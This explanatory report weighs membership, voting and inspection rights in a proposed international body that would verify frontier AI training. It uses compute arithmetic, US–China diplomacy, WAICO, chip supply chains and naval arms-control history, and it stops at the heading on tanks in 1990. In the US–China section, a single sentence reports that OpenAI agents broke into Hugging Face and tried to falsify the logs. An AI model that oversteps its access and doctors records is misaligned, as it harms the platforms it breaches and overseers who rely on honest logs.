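# Membership and great-power representation in an international body verifying frontier AI training

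## What the body would check and where governments stand

An international body for verifying frontier AI training would let states check whether one another's largest AI projects follow rules they have agreed. "Frontier AI" means the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba build in China. No such body exists as of 4 December 2026, but researchers have proposed many, and in September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating one. The proposals disagree on which states must belong, whether rivals such as the United States and China need equal standing, and what any one member could block.

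### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Chips pass text and other data through the model in batches, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The main run starts from random parameters and can last months. Later runs adjust a finished model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems, and a treaty would have to settle whether their computation counts towards the total.

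Compute is the field's word for both the specialised chips and the calculations they perform. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: roughly, a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the size of a run with a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. (Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections.) A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about

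$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

An outsider can reach the same figure from the hardware. The Nvidia H100, a chip that serves as the yardstick for others (hence "H100-equivalents"), performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose the run gets 40 per cent of that. With 50,000 chips working for 70 days:

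$$50{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times 70 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The first route depends on what the developer discloses about the model, while the second depends mostly on things a visitor can count. The weak point in the second is the 0.4. If the developer claims 0.3 instead, the estimate for the same chips over the same 70 days falls to about $9 \times 10^{25}$.

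That difference matters because rules tend to set a FLOP threshold above which some duty begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. The cluster in the example would pass the European threshold in about six days and the Californian one in about 59. If the developer's figure of 30 per cent were accepted, the finished run would fall below the Californian threshold. No international threshold exists. Any fixed threshold would also become outdated as training compute grows. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates in *Verification of Frontier AI* that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, which is a sixteenfold increase every two years.

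### What verification means here

The Board, a group of independent scientists whose views do not bind the UN, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It considers compute one of the most promising things to check because large clusters of chips occupy buildings, and their owners can count them and deny access to them, whereas anyone can copy code and data. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. Checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and spread, so the Board says a scheme would have to begin with other techniques, such as developers' own reports and cryptographic audit trails.

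Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Board judges that methods for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to satisfy an outside party. It thinks that checks are possible now or soon on how much compute a developer used, where, for what purpose and on which data, and on whether the developer followed a stated testing procedure. A body relying on these checks could find that a training run was too large or that the developer had skipped required tests, but it could not certify that the resulting model was safe.

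### One declared run, step by step

Under an imaginary treaty with invented thresholds, states must declare any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and no run may exceed $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A developer in State A plans the run just described.

Verification starts when the developer declares the planned training run to its government, which passes the declaration to the verifying body. The declaration lists one site, 50,000 H100-equivalents, 70 days and $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. In the reporting scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the company that owns the data centre must confirm that the declaration exists before releasing the machines. That company may well answer to a different government from the developer's.

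The inspectorate, the body's technical staff, next compares the declaration with purchase records, chip counts and electricity use. The chip count is right, but the site ran at full load for 100 days, 30 more than declared. At about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a day, training on the extra days would have added roughly $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, bringing the run to $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ and over the ceiling. If the chips spent those days answering customers' questions instead, the extra computation would not count under the treaty. The inspectorate cannot tell from the records alone which happened.

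So inspectors visit the site, under whatever rules protect the developer's secrets. (If the doubt had concerned a building that State A never declared, another party could have asked for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site.) The inspectors conclude that the chips continued training the same model, and they report this as a finding, stating how sure they are. The finding goes to the council, the small group of states that makes the political decisions. The council may ask for an explanation, order State A to halt further training of the model, or tell data-centre owners in every member state to refuse the developer service.

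States took part in that story in five separate ways, and negotiators can trade one against another.

State A had to declare because it was a party, a state bound by the agreement. It would have had the same duty without a seat on the council, just as most members of the International Atomic Energy Agency have duties but no seat on its 35-member board. A council seat gives a state a say in the response, but how much of a say depends on the voting rules. For example, the council could use weighted votes that total 100, with 30 for State A, 25 for its rival State B, and 45 shared among seven other states. If an order to halt needs 75 votes, State A can protect its own developer even though the treaty gives it no veto, because the other members have only 70 votes. State B cannot do the same, because the other members have exactly 75 votes without it. If the threshold were 65, State A could not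 block an order alone either. An express veto, like those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would survive any such change in the threshold or the vote weights.

Supplying inspectors is also separate from holding a seat or votes. A small state with good engineers but no council seat could have its nationals inspecting State A's data centre, while State A might refuse every inspector from State B, despite State B's 25 votes. State B could then vote on findings it had no part in making. A government that asks for "parity" in such a body could mean equal seats, equal votes, equal power to block or equal access to the evidence, and State A and State B might value these very differently.

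### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies would make most of the declarations, have so far agreed to little beyond talks. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The current series of talks began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiating teams discussed AI again shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington in late September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

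That summit produced two nearly identical statements. The American one is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the passage in which the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, promise a next exchange "by November 2026", and agree to set up a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reproduces the Chinese text, which has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". Neither passage mentions declarations, thresholds or inspections. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI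 incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke at the White House of keeping it under human control.

An incident channel carries whatever one government chooses to tell the other about an event that has already happened, and gives the recipient no way to verify it. In the worked example, thirty undeclared days of training broke the treaty's ceiling but harmed nobody, so there was no incident to report. Even an honest message could be wrong. According to the American broadcaster VOA's account of the channel, the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to falsify the logs. Washington and Moscow had a hotline from 1963, but they had no treaty limits on nuclear missiles until 1972, and no treaty that let inspectors from each side into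 the other's missile bases until 1987.

The channel may still lay some useful groundwork. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying the other side, and probably technical staff to run the exchange. A verifying body would need something similar for training runs. But the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution with both the technical capacity to evaluate models and authority over national security. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, went further, suggesting that the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

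### What came of the November exchange

Nine days before Trump and Xi met again, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the meeting to advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would have been a small step towards verification, since an inspectorate needs tests that both sides accept.

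Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent singled out their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers the use of AI, not its training, and no means of checking it was reported. AsiaOne's report does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or the incident channel. In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks. One aggregator, BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Bessent did not use the phrase in his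 reported remarks, and without a published text the claim deserves little weight.

The promised exchange therefore took place on time if the leaders' own conversation counts as one. If it was meant to involve officials comparing test methods or fixing a threshold for incident reports, there is no public sign of it as of 4 December. There is also no public sign of an opening date for the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

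On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, including by remote rental, and Beijing objected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that rented capacity in another country is a loophole, so a verifying body would also want some control over it. But the United States was using that control to hold back China, another prospective member, which will make it harder to present chip records as neutral evidence. On 20 November Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards. He also said that "Whoever wins SI wins" and that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

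### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Other governments have called for an institution. On 21 September 2026, days before the Washington summit, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement calls on companies to submit to mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

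The wording is cautious, since to "enable" verification could mean running an inspectorate or publishing methods for national agencies to apply. The thresholds also differ in kind from those in the worked example. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, but can detect a capability only by testing a trained or partly trained model. If an institution convened states at that point, much of the training would already be over. The Call is not binding and leaves seats, votes and vetoes open. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), points out that it creates no agency and specifies no threshold. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call.

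Twenty-two people signed the statement at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. Others can still sign it. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) had signed at launch.

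## Choosing the states that must be members

A verifying body would need members beyond the states whose leaders chose to sign the Finnish-Norwegian Call. The worked example shows how to identify them, because each step of the verification depended on a government. The developer's home government can compel the declaration. Only the government of the place where the data centre stands can let the inspectors in. The company that owns the machines answers mainly to the country where it is headquartered, and the purchase records begin with chip designers and manufacturers, which are in about half a dozen places. A state with none of these powers can still contribute money, engineers and legitimacy, but the inspectorate could do its work without that state.

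### How few chips are enough

Recruiting the countries with the most compute until the members hold, say, 90 per cent of the world's total would not be enough, because a run can reach the imaginary treaty's ceiling with a tiny share of that total. The 50,000 chips in the worked example performed about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a day, or $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ each. At that rate, a run reaches the ceiling of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP after about 4.4 million chip-days, which is 88 days for 50,000 chips or a year for 12,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 12,000 is 0.07 per cent.

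Suppose the members hold 93 per cent of the world's chips. The other 7 per cent is 1.2 million chips, enough for about 100 training runs up to the ceiling, each lasting a year. Many of those chips would be in clusters too small for such a run, or in use for other work, but a government that wanted to cheat would need only one large cluster. A negotiator should therefore worry more about the largest cluster outside the treaty than about the members' total.

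The list also depends on the compute ceiling. At $10^{27}$ FLOP, a year-long run needs about 80,000 chips, or half a per cent of the world's stock, and far fewer countries could host one. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country that falls well short today may qualify in two years. A rule requiring membership of any state that hosts more than a stated number of chips would therefore be safer than a list of names.

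### Compute by location, owner and user

Published estimates of national compute differ partly because some measure it by location, some by owner and some by user. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures location by comparing the performance of each country's clusters of GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) also goes by location, but adds up the power capacity of data centres built for AI. Other estimates go by owner. Epoch AI counts the chips held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes a figure for China from Epoch's data. The writer Dror Poleg goes by user, and charts the training compute of notable models according to their developers' country, also using Epoch's data.

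| Chips assigned by | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (performance, May 2025) | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Location (power, disclosed plans for 2030) | 73% | 5% | *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* |
| Owner | 71% for five companies alone (chips, end of 2025) | about 11% (power) | Epoch AI; Europe 2031 |
| User (training compute, to August 2026) | nearly all, together with China | nearly all, together with the US | Poleg |

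The 5 per cent figure for China looks too low to use for planning, because it is based on publicly disclosed projects and Chinese operators probably disclose fewer of theirs. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031. That figure is compatible with the 11 per cent already in the table because the two have different dates and units. Neither includes chips that Chinese developers rent from foreign owners abroad.

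The two countries' dominance is clearest in where developers are based. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of percentage shares. The index is near 500 for companies that develop frontier models, equivalent to 20 firms with equal shares, but it exceeds 5,000 for their home countries, where two countries with equal shares would score 5,000. The two governments could therefore compel most of the declarations, even though there are many developers.

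A list of states based on developers alone would still miss much of the compute that matters. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier companies. A cluster that runs models for customers this month could be used to train one next month, so the inspectorate would have to watch it too.

### An American data centre in Malaysia

According to Europe 2031, companies plan data centres of several hundred megawatts in Malaysia and other countries. Suppose an American company builds a 280-megawatt data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a developer in France. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, it would hold 200,000 chips, which could pass the $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ ceiling in 22 days. The chips would count as Malaysian if they were assigned to states by location, American if by owner, and French if by user.

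If the United States joins the treaty and Malaysia does not, the US government can make the American company hand over its usage records and cut off the developer, but it cannot send inspectors into the site. China, as another member, would then have to rely on the company's account of what happened there. If Malaysia joins and the United States does not, inspectors can count the chips, but the developer's records may be on a server in Virginia. If France is the only one of the three to join, the developer has to declare its training run, but nobody outside the project can check the declaration.

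The treaty could require the host state to admit inspectors, the owner's state to secure the records, and the developer's state to declare the run, so that it is counted only once. For this site, all three would have to be parties. If one had to stay out, losing France, the developer's state, would do the least damage, because inspectors could still learn from the building and the records that an undeclared run had taken place.

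### The states that make the chips

Chipmaking states matter even if they host little training, because they know how many chips exist. American firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the chip design, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), while Asian firms such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea run most of the plants. The American firm Micron and Asian makers supply the memory. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the leading seller of AI accelerators, the specialised chips, has 86 per cent of the market.

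Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts five places that control the chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He writes that many steps in chipmaking have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59. He thinks a basic registry of chips could start with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta).

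The five states would contribute in different ways. Taiwan and South Korea can report finished chips and memory, which the inspectorate could compare with the chips that members declare. The Netherlands and Japan mostly supply machines and materials for chip factories, so they would contribute by stopping outsiders from building a rival chip supply. They could do that through export rules without joining the body, but they would have little reason to keep to rules they had no say in.

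Even a good registry that lost track of only 1 per cent of today's stock would miss 171,000 chips, enough for 14 year-long runs up to the ceiling. It would also omit most of the chips China makes for itself. Stanford HAI describes the share of world compute that comes from the Chinese company Huawei as small but growing. China therefore also belongs on the list of chipmaking states. Its absence from Belfield's list of five reflects the market of 2024, when he could call all five American allies. Outsiders can estimate some of the missing chips using the database of AI chip imports in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which combines customs records with data on domestic production.

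### Taiwan

Taiwan is not a UN member, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and Beijing claims it as a province. A treaty open to "all states" would therefore leave out the place with the best chip production records.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with this problem since December 1971, when its board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China. The agency's inspectors continued to apply safeguards in Taiwan, checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use, under agreements that included a three-way one with Taipei and Washington. The agency has treated its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental. Beijing joined the agency in 1984 and has tolerated the practice.

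A verifying body could copy the arrangement almost clause for clause. Taiwan's authorities, the United States and the body would sign an agreement that lets inspectors check TSMC's output and shipments. Taiwan would have no seat, and the body's reports would use a name that Beijing tolerates. (The World Trade Organization offers a more generous model. It admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", with full membership.)

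The nuclear analogy is weakest on leverage. Taiwan's reactors ran on technology and fuel that the United States could withhold, and after a Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected in 1988 with evidence of weapons work, the United States pressed Taiwan into closing the research reactor involved. With chips, Taiwan is the supplier. The United States could still press TSMC through Nvidia's orders or access to American design software, but it would be asking Taiwan to open its most valuable company to a body in which China might have a large say and Taiwan none. China was also outside the IAEA when the nuclear arrangement began, whereas this time it would be negotiating from the start and could demand wording that Taiwan cannot accept. If the agreement failed, the fallback would be to count chips using the records of Nvidia and the other design firms that buy them.

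### A core of two

The body could start with the United States and China and let others join. About 90 per cent of GPU cluster performance was located in these two countries in May 2025, according to Epoch, and nearly all frontier training takes place there. Two delegations can also settle technical details faster than twenty. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, starts from a coalition led by the two countries.

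The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) grew in a similar way. The American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Other governments obtained changes, including a stronger commitment to disarmament talks, before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. But France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. An AI treaty could wait that long for a holdout only if the holdout lacked chips, and the calculation above suggests that 12,000 chips might be enough.

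The core would therefore need hosts such as Malaysia to join quickly, and the obvious inducement is continued access to chips and rented compute. The body would be most vulnerable in its first months, when developers in both founding countries could move work to countries that had not signed, and when there would be no other members to keep it going if the two founders quarrelled.

### An allied club backed by chips

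Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely. His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the network of government testing institutes that ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form. The institutes would first agree on how to test models. The agency would then check that companies had published what they promised, later monitor data centres remotely, and finally try out visits, perhaps limited to randomly chosen racks, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

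Belfield proposes using access to chips to press states to join. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This copies the NPT, which requires safeguards on the nuclear material and equipment that its parties export to non-nuclear-weapon states. An excluded country could regain access by coming into compliance. Belfield argues that the threat would be effective because chips become obsolete quickly and nobody can stockpile enough of them.

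Stanford HAI's growth figure supports him on competition. If a country with 11 per cent of world compute received no new chips for a year while everyone else's stock grew 3.3-fold, its share would fall below 4 per cent, but its existing chips would still work. China's 11 per cent of the current stock would be about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which could perform $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in under three days. Even if Chinese chips do only half as much work per watt as the average, this would take under five days. Denying chips can therefore keep an outsider from leading the field, but a large outsider could still exceed a fixed compute ceiling.

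A club without China could build confidence among its members and establish shared testing practices that a larger body might adopt, but it could not assure them that nobody was training above the limit. Belfield himself says that democratic allies should not be held back by safeguards that others ignore, and a binding ceiling on allied developers alone would hold them back in that way. He also concedes that the chip agreement could look like an unfair divide between haves and have-nots, and that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

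### The chipmakers and the two powers

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the compute that anyone may use to train or run AI. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips. He thinks this is feasible because a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. By that reasoning, the essential members are the governments that can give those companies orders and the two powers where most training happens. Adding China to Belfield's five makes six, with Taiwan under a special arrangement.

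The advantage is that the limit would travel with the chip. Belfield describes several features that could do this. One checks the chip's location by timing its reply to a coded challenge. Since signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the sender. Another restricts the connections between chips, so that a buyer cannot join thousands of them into one training cluster. The most drastic makes a chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate. With certificates, the limit would apply to the American data centre in Malaysia even if Malaysia signed nothing.

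The 17 million H100-equivalents already in use mostly lack such features. These chips will matter less as newer ones arrive, but a training run at the ceiling needs so few chips that the old ones would remain a danger for years. In the meantime, inspectors would have to visit the buildings that house them, and the six could not authorise visits on other countries' territory. Other governments would also very likely want a say in who issues the certificates before buying chips that a foreign certificate can switch off. The six would therefore probably come under pressure to admit more members as soon as the chip features, their best tool, worked.

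### Near-universal membership and WAICO

In Shanghai in July 2026, António Guterres argued for a large body, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). People everywhere would bear the consequences of a failed training run, and universal membership would leave no country where a run could escape verification. The institution proposed in the Call would also start from the UN's members.

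A body with many members would not need to send inspectors to all of them. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify jurisdictions, much as international bodies audit states' oversight of aviation. The organisation would check whether a country's own regulator can find and control large training runs. A country without big data centres could be certified with a suitable law and a small office.

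Guterres was speaking at the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Five more, including Vietnam and Iran, sent representatives to sign on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister counted 38 founders. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted it in November.

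It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from Клерк.ру, says that it takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the date may belong to only one of them. Many founders had not finished ratification when Anna Sytnik analysed the text in the autumn in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

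Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, reports that any state may join WAICO and that each member has one vote on its council. The council is to seek consensus and, failing that, decide by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military training run. It creates a council and a secretariat but no standing independent body of scientists, and members are to settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. She mentions no duty to declare training runs and no right to inspect them. WAICO's stated work is training, joint projects and common standards, so it would need new powers to verify anything.

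WAICO's membership is not universal either. No G7 or EU country had joined, and of the 11 BRICS members, India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia stayed out. Of the places that control the chip supply chain, only China is a member. Some governments are trying to keep ties with both sides. South Africa belongs to WAICO, and its leader also signed the Call. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, a month before it signed the Shanghai agreement. According to Sytnik, Washington has since drafted a warning that Pax Silica members who join WAICO could be expelled from the alliance. If the threat became policy, it would make a single body with wide membership harder to build, since many host states would have to choose between access to American chips and a vote in WAICO.

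### Including China

Everything so far points towards including China if the purpose is to verify a limit on training. China has the second-largest stock of compute, is home to many of the frontier developers, and can make some of its own chips. If it is not a member, inspectors cannot enter the buildings that American officials would most want them to see. Belfield accepts that having all the main states developing frontier AI in one forum would reduce the risk of undercutting. He doubts that this can happen, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American and allied fear of espionage.

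Espionage is the most serious of these concerns for the design. Inspectors who learn enough to verify a run may also learn how a developer arranges its chips, how it protects its models and what it is about to release. Excluding China would remove one route for that knowledge to leak, but it would also leave the body with no inspectors in China. China might also join in order to slow the body down from within, and it could suspect the United States of doing the same.

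On export controls, Xi told the Shanghai conference that governments should not be "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reads this as a rebuke of American policy. Xi also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). To Beijing, a treaty that withholds chips from non-members could look like the existing controls with more countries taking part. Belfield answers that the existing controls give China no way to get them lifted, while his agreement would relax them in return for verified assurances.

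Belfield's bargain works only if the United States would actually sell chips to China. US export controls are meant to keep China behind, and selling it chips would strengthen a rival even if China complied with every rule on training. A negotiator could test the offer by asking for a clause that allows exports to a party in good standing unless the inspectorate has reported a violation. If the United States refused, China would gain little from the bargain and would join only if it wanted the treaty for its own safety.

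The offer may also be losing value. InfoCom reports that Nvidia said in its annual report that it had in effect been shut out of China's data-centre chip market by the end of its fiscal year 2026, and that this had helped competitors expand their customer and developer communities. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it has an interest in making this claim. But a Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips will concede less in return for a promise of American ones. The allied club is often presented as a first stage, with China to follow, but on this evidence its offer becomes less valuable to China with each year of waiting.

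A workable compromise would be for the allied institutes to keep agreeing on tests among themselves, but leave thresholds, inspection rights and export terms open until China joins the negotiations. Of any rules written without China, those would be the hardest to get it to accept later.

### Whether breadth costs access

A common claim is that wider membership gives more states a voice in such a body but leaves inspectors with less access. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They compared 15 AI governance instruments and found that Western-led clubs, which mostly screen members by shared values, concentrate on rights and safety, whereas WAICO's design accepts minimal common norms in exchange for a broad membership.

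They also scored each instrument's institutional machinery, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. From their figures, the four universal instruments average 2.0 out of 5 and the nine narrowest average 3.1. This is weak support for the claim, because the score does not measure inspection and most of the gap comes from an outdated score for WAICO. WAICO earned one point when they were writing in June 2026. It now has a signed agreement that provides for a secretariat, annual dues and voting rules, so it would score four or five, raising the universal average to between 2.8 and 3.0.

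Arms control offers a better test, and its record is mixed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had two parties and let inspectors into missile bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and they have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many parties but no inspectors. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding them because it feared losing trade secrets. The number of parties did not decide what inspections each treaty allowed, and what inspectors might see, and whom that would embarrass or enrich, seems to have mattered more.

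Broad membership did have a drawback in the NPT, which treats the strongest states more leniently. It obliges non-nuclear members to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Under an AI treaty on that pattern, inspectors would check Malaysia thoroughly, while the United States and China, where most of the training takes place, would be exempt. Small states may also gain little influence by joining. Sytnik points out that equal votes in WAICO's council do not mean equal influence over how the secretariat prepares decisions.

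The risk of leaks is the best argument for a small membership, but that risk depends on how many governments see the inspectors' raw data, and a state can be a party without seeing any. Suppose that each government with access has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking the data, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10 per cent with five governments, 51 per cent with 35 and 98 per cent with 193. No developer would open its data centre if 193 governments had access. If the data stay with the inspectorate and the parties receive only its findings, adding Togo to the treaty would not endanger OpenAI's secrets. The duty to admit inspectors could depend on how many chips a state hosts, with no exemption for the states that host the most.

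## Why arms treaties balanced forces and how compute differs

Before joining, the United States and China would each want to know whether the treaty left it weaker than the other. Arms negotiators have usually addressed this concern by setting a ratio, as with battleships, or an equal limit, as with the tanks of two alliances. This made sense because ships and tanks fight other ships and tanks, but training runs do not fight each other. A state could also break a limit on training with the 12,000 chips discussed earlier, a tiny share of the world's total. How the two sides compare would matter again if the treaty collapsed and they raced.

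### Battleships in 1922

Five naval powers met in Washington in the winter of 1921–22 to end a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. One aim stated in the preamble to their treaty was to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The United States and the British Empire could each replace their old ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each (UK Foreign Office, 1924). No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so at the maximum size this allowed 15 ships each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

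The ratio mattered because fleets destroy each other. Under a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. It follows that the difference between the squares of the two numbers stays constant throughout the battle. If 15 American ships met nine Japanese ships of equal quality and both sides fought to the end, the Americans would have

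$$\sqrt{15^2 - 9^2} = \sqrt{144} = 12$$

ships left. They would lose three ships and Japan would lose all nine. Real battles are messier, but by this rule Japan's 60 per cent of the ships gave it only 36 per cent of the fighting power.

Japan could accept this partly because it was unlikely to face the whole American fleet. The United States and Britain had to divide their navies between the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to RGS History's *Washington Conference 1921 Information Sheet* (2015). If the Americans kept six of their 15 ships in the Atlantic, they would have nine in the Pacific, the same number as Japan. Japan also obtained a promise from both countries not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases from which to challenge it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without such bases, an American fleet would have had to cross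 the ocean and fight far from a well-equipped port.

The bargain lasted 14 years. The treaty did not limit the number of smaller ships or submarines, so the powers kept competing in those. Many Japanese officers also resented a ratio that ranked their country below the other two, and Japan left in 1936 after failing to get equality.

### Tanks in 1990

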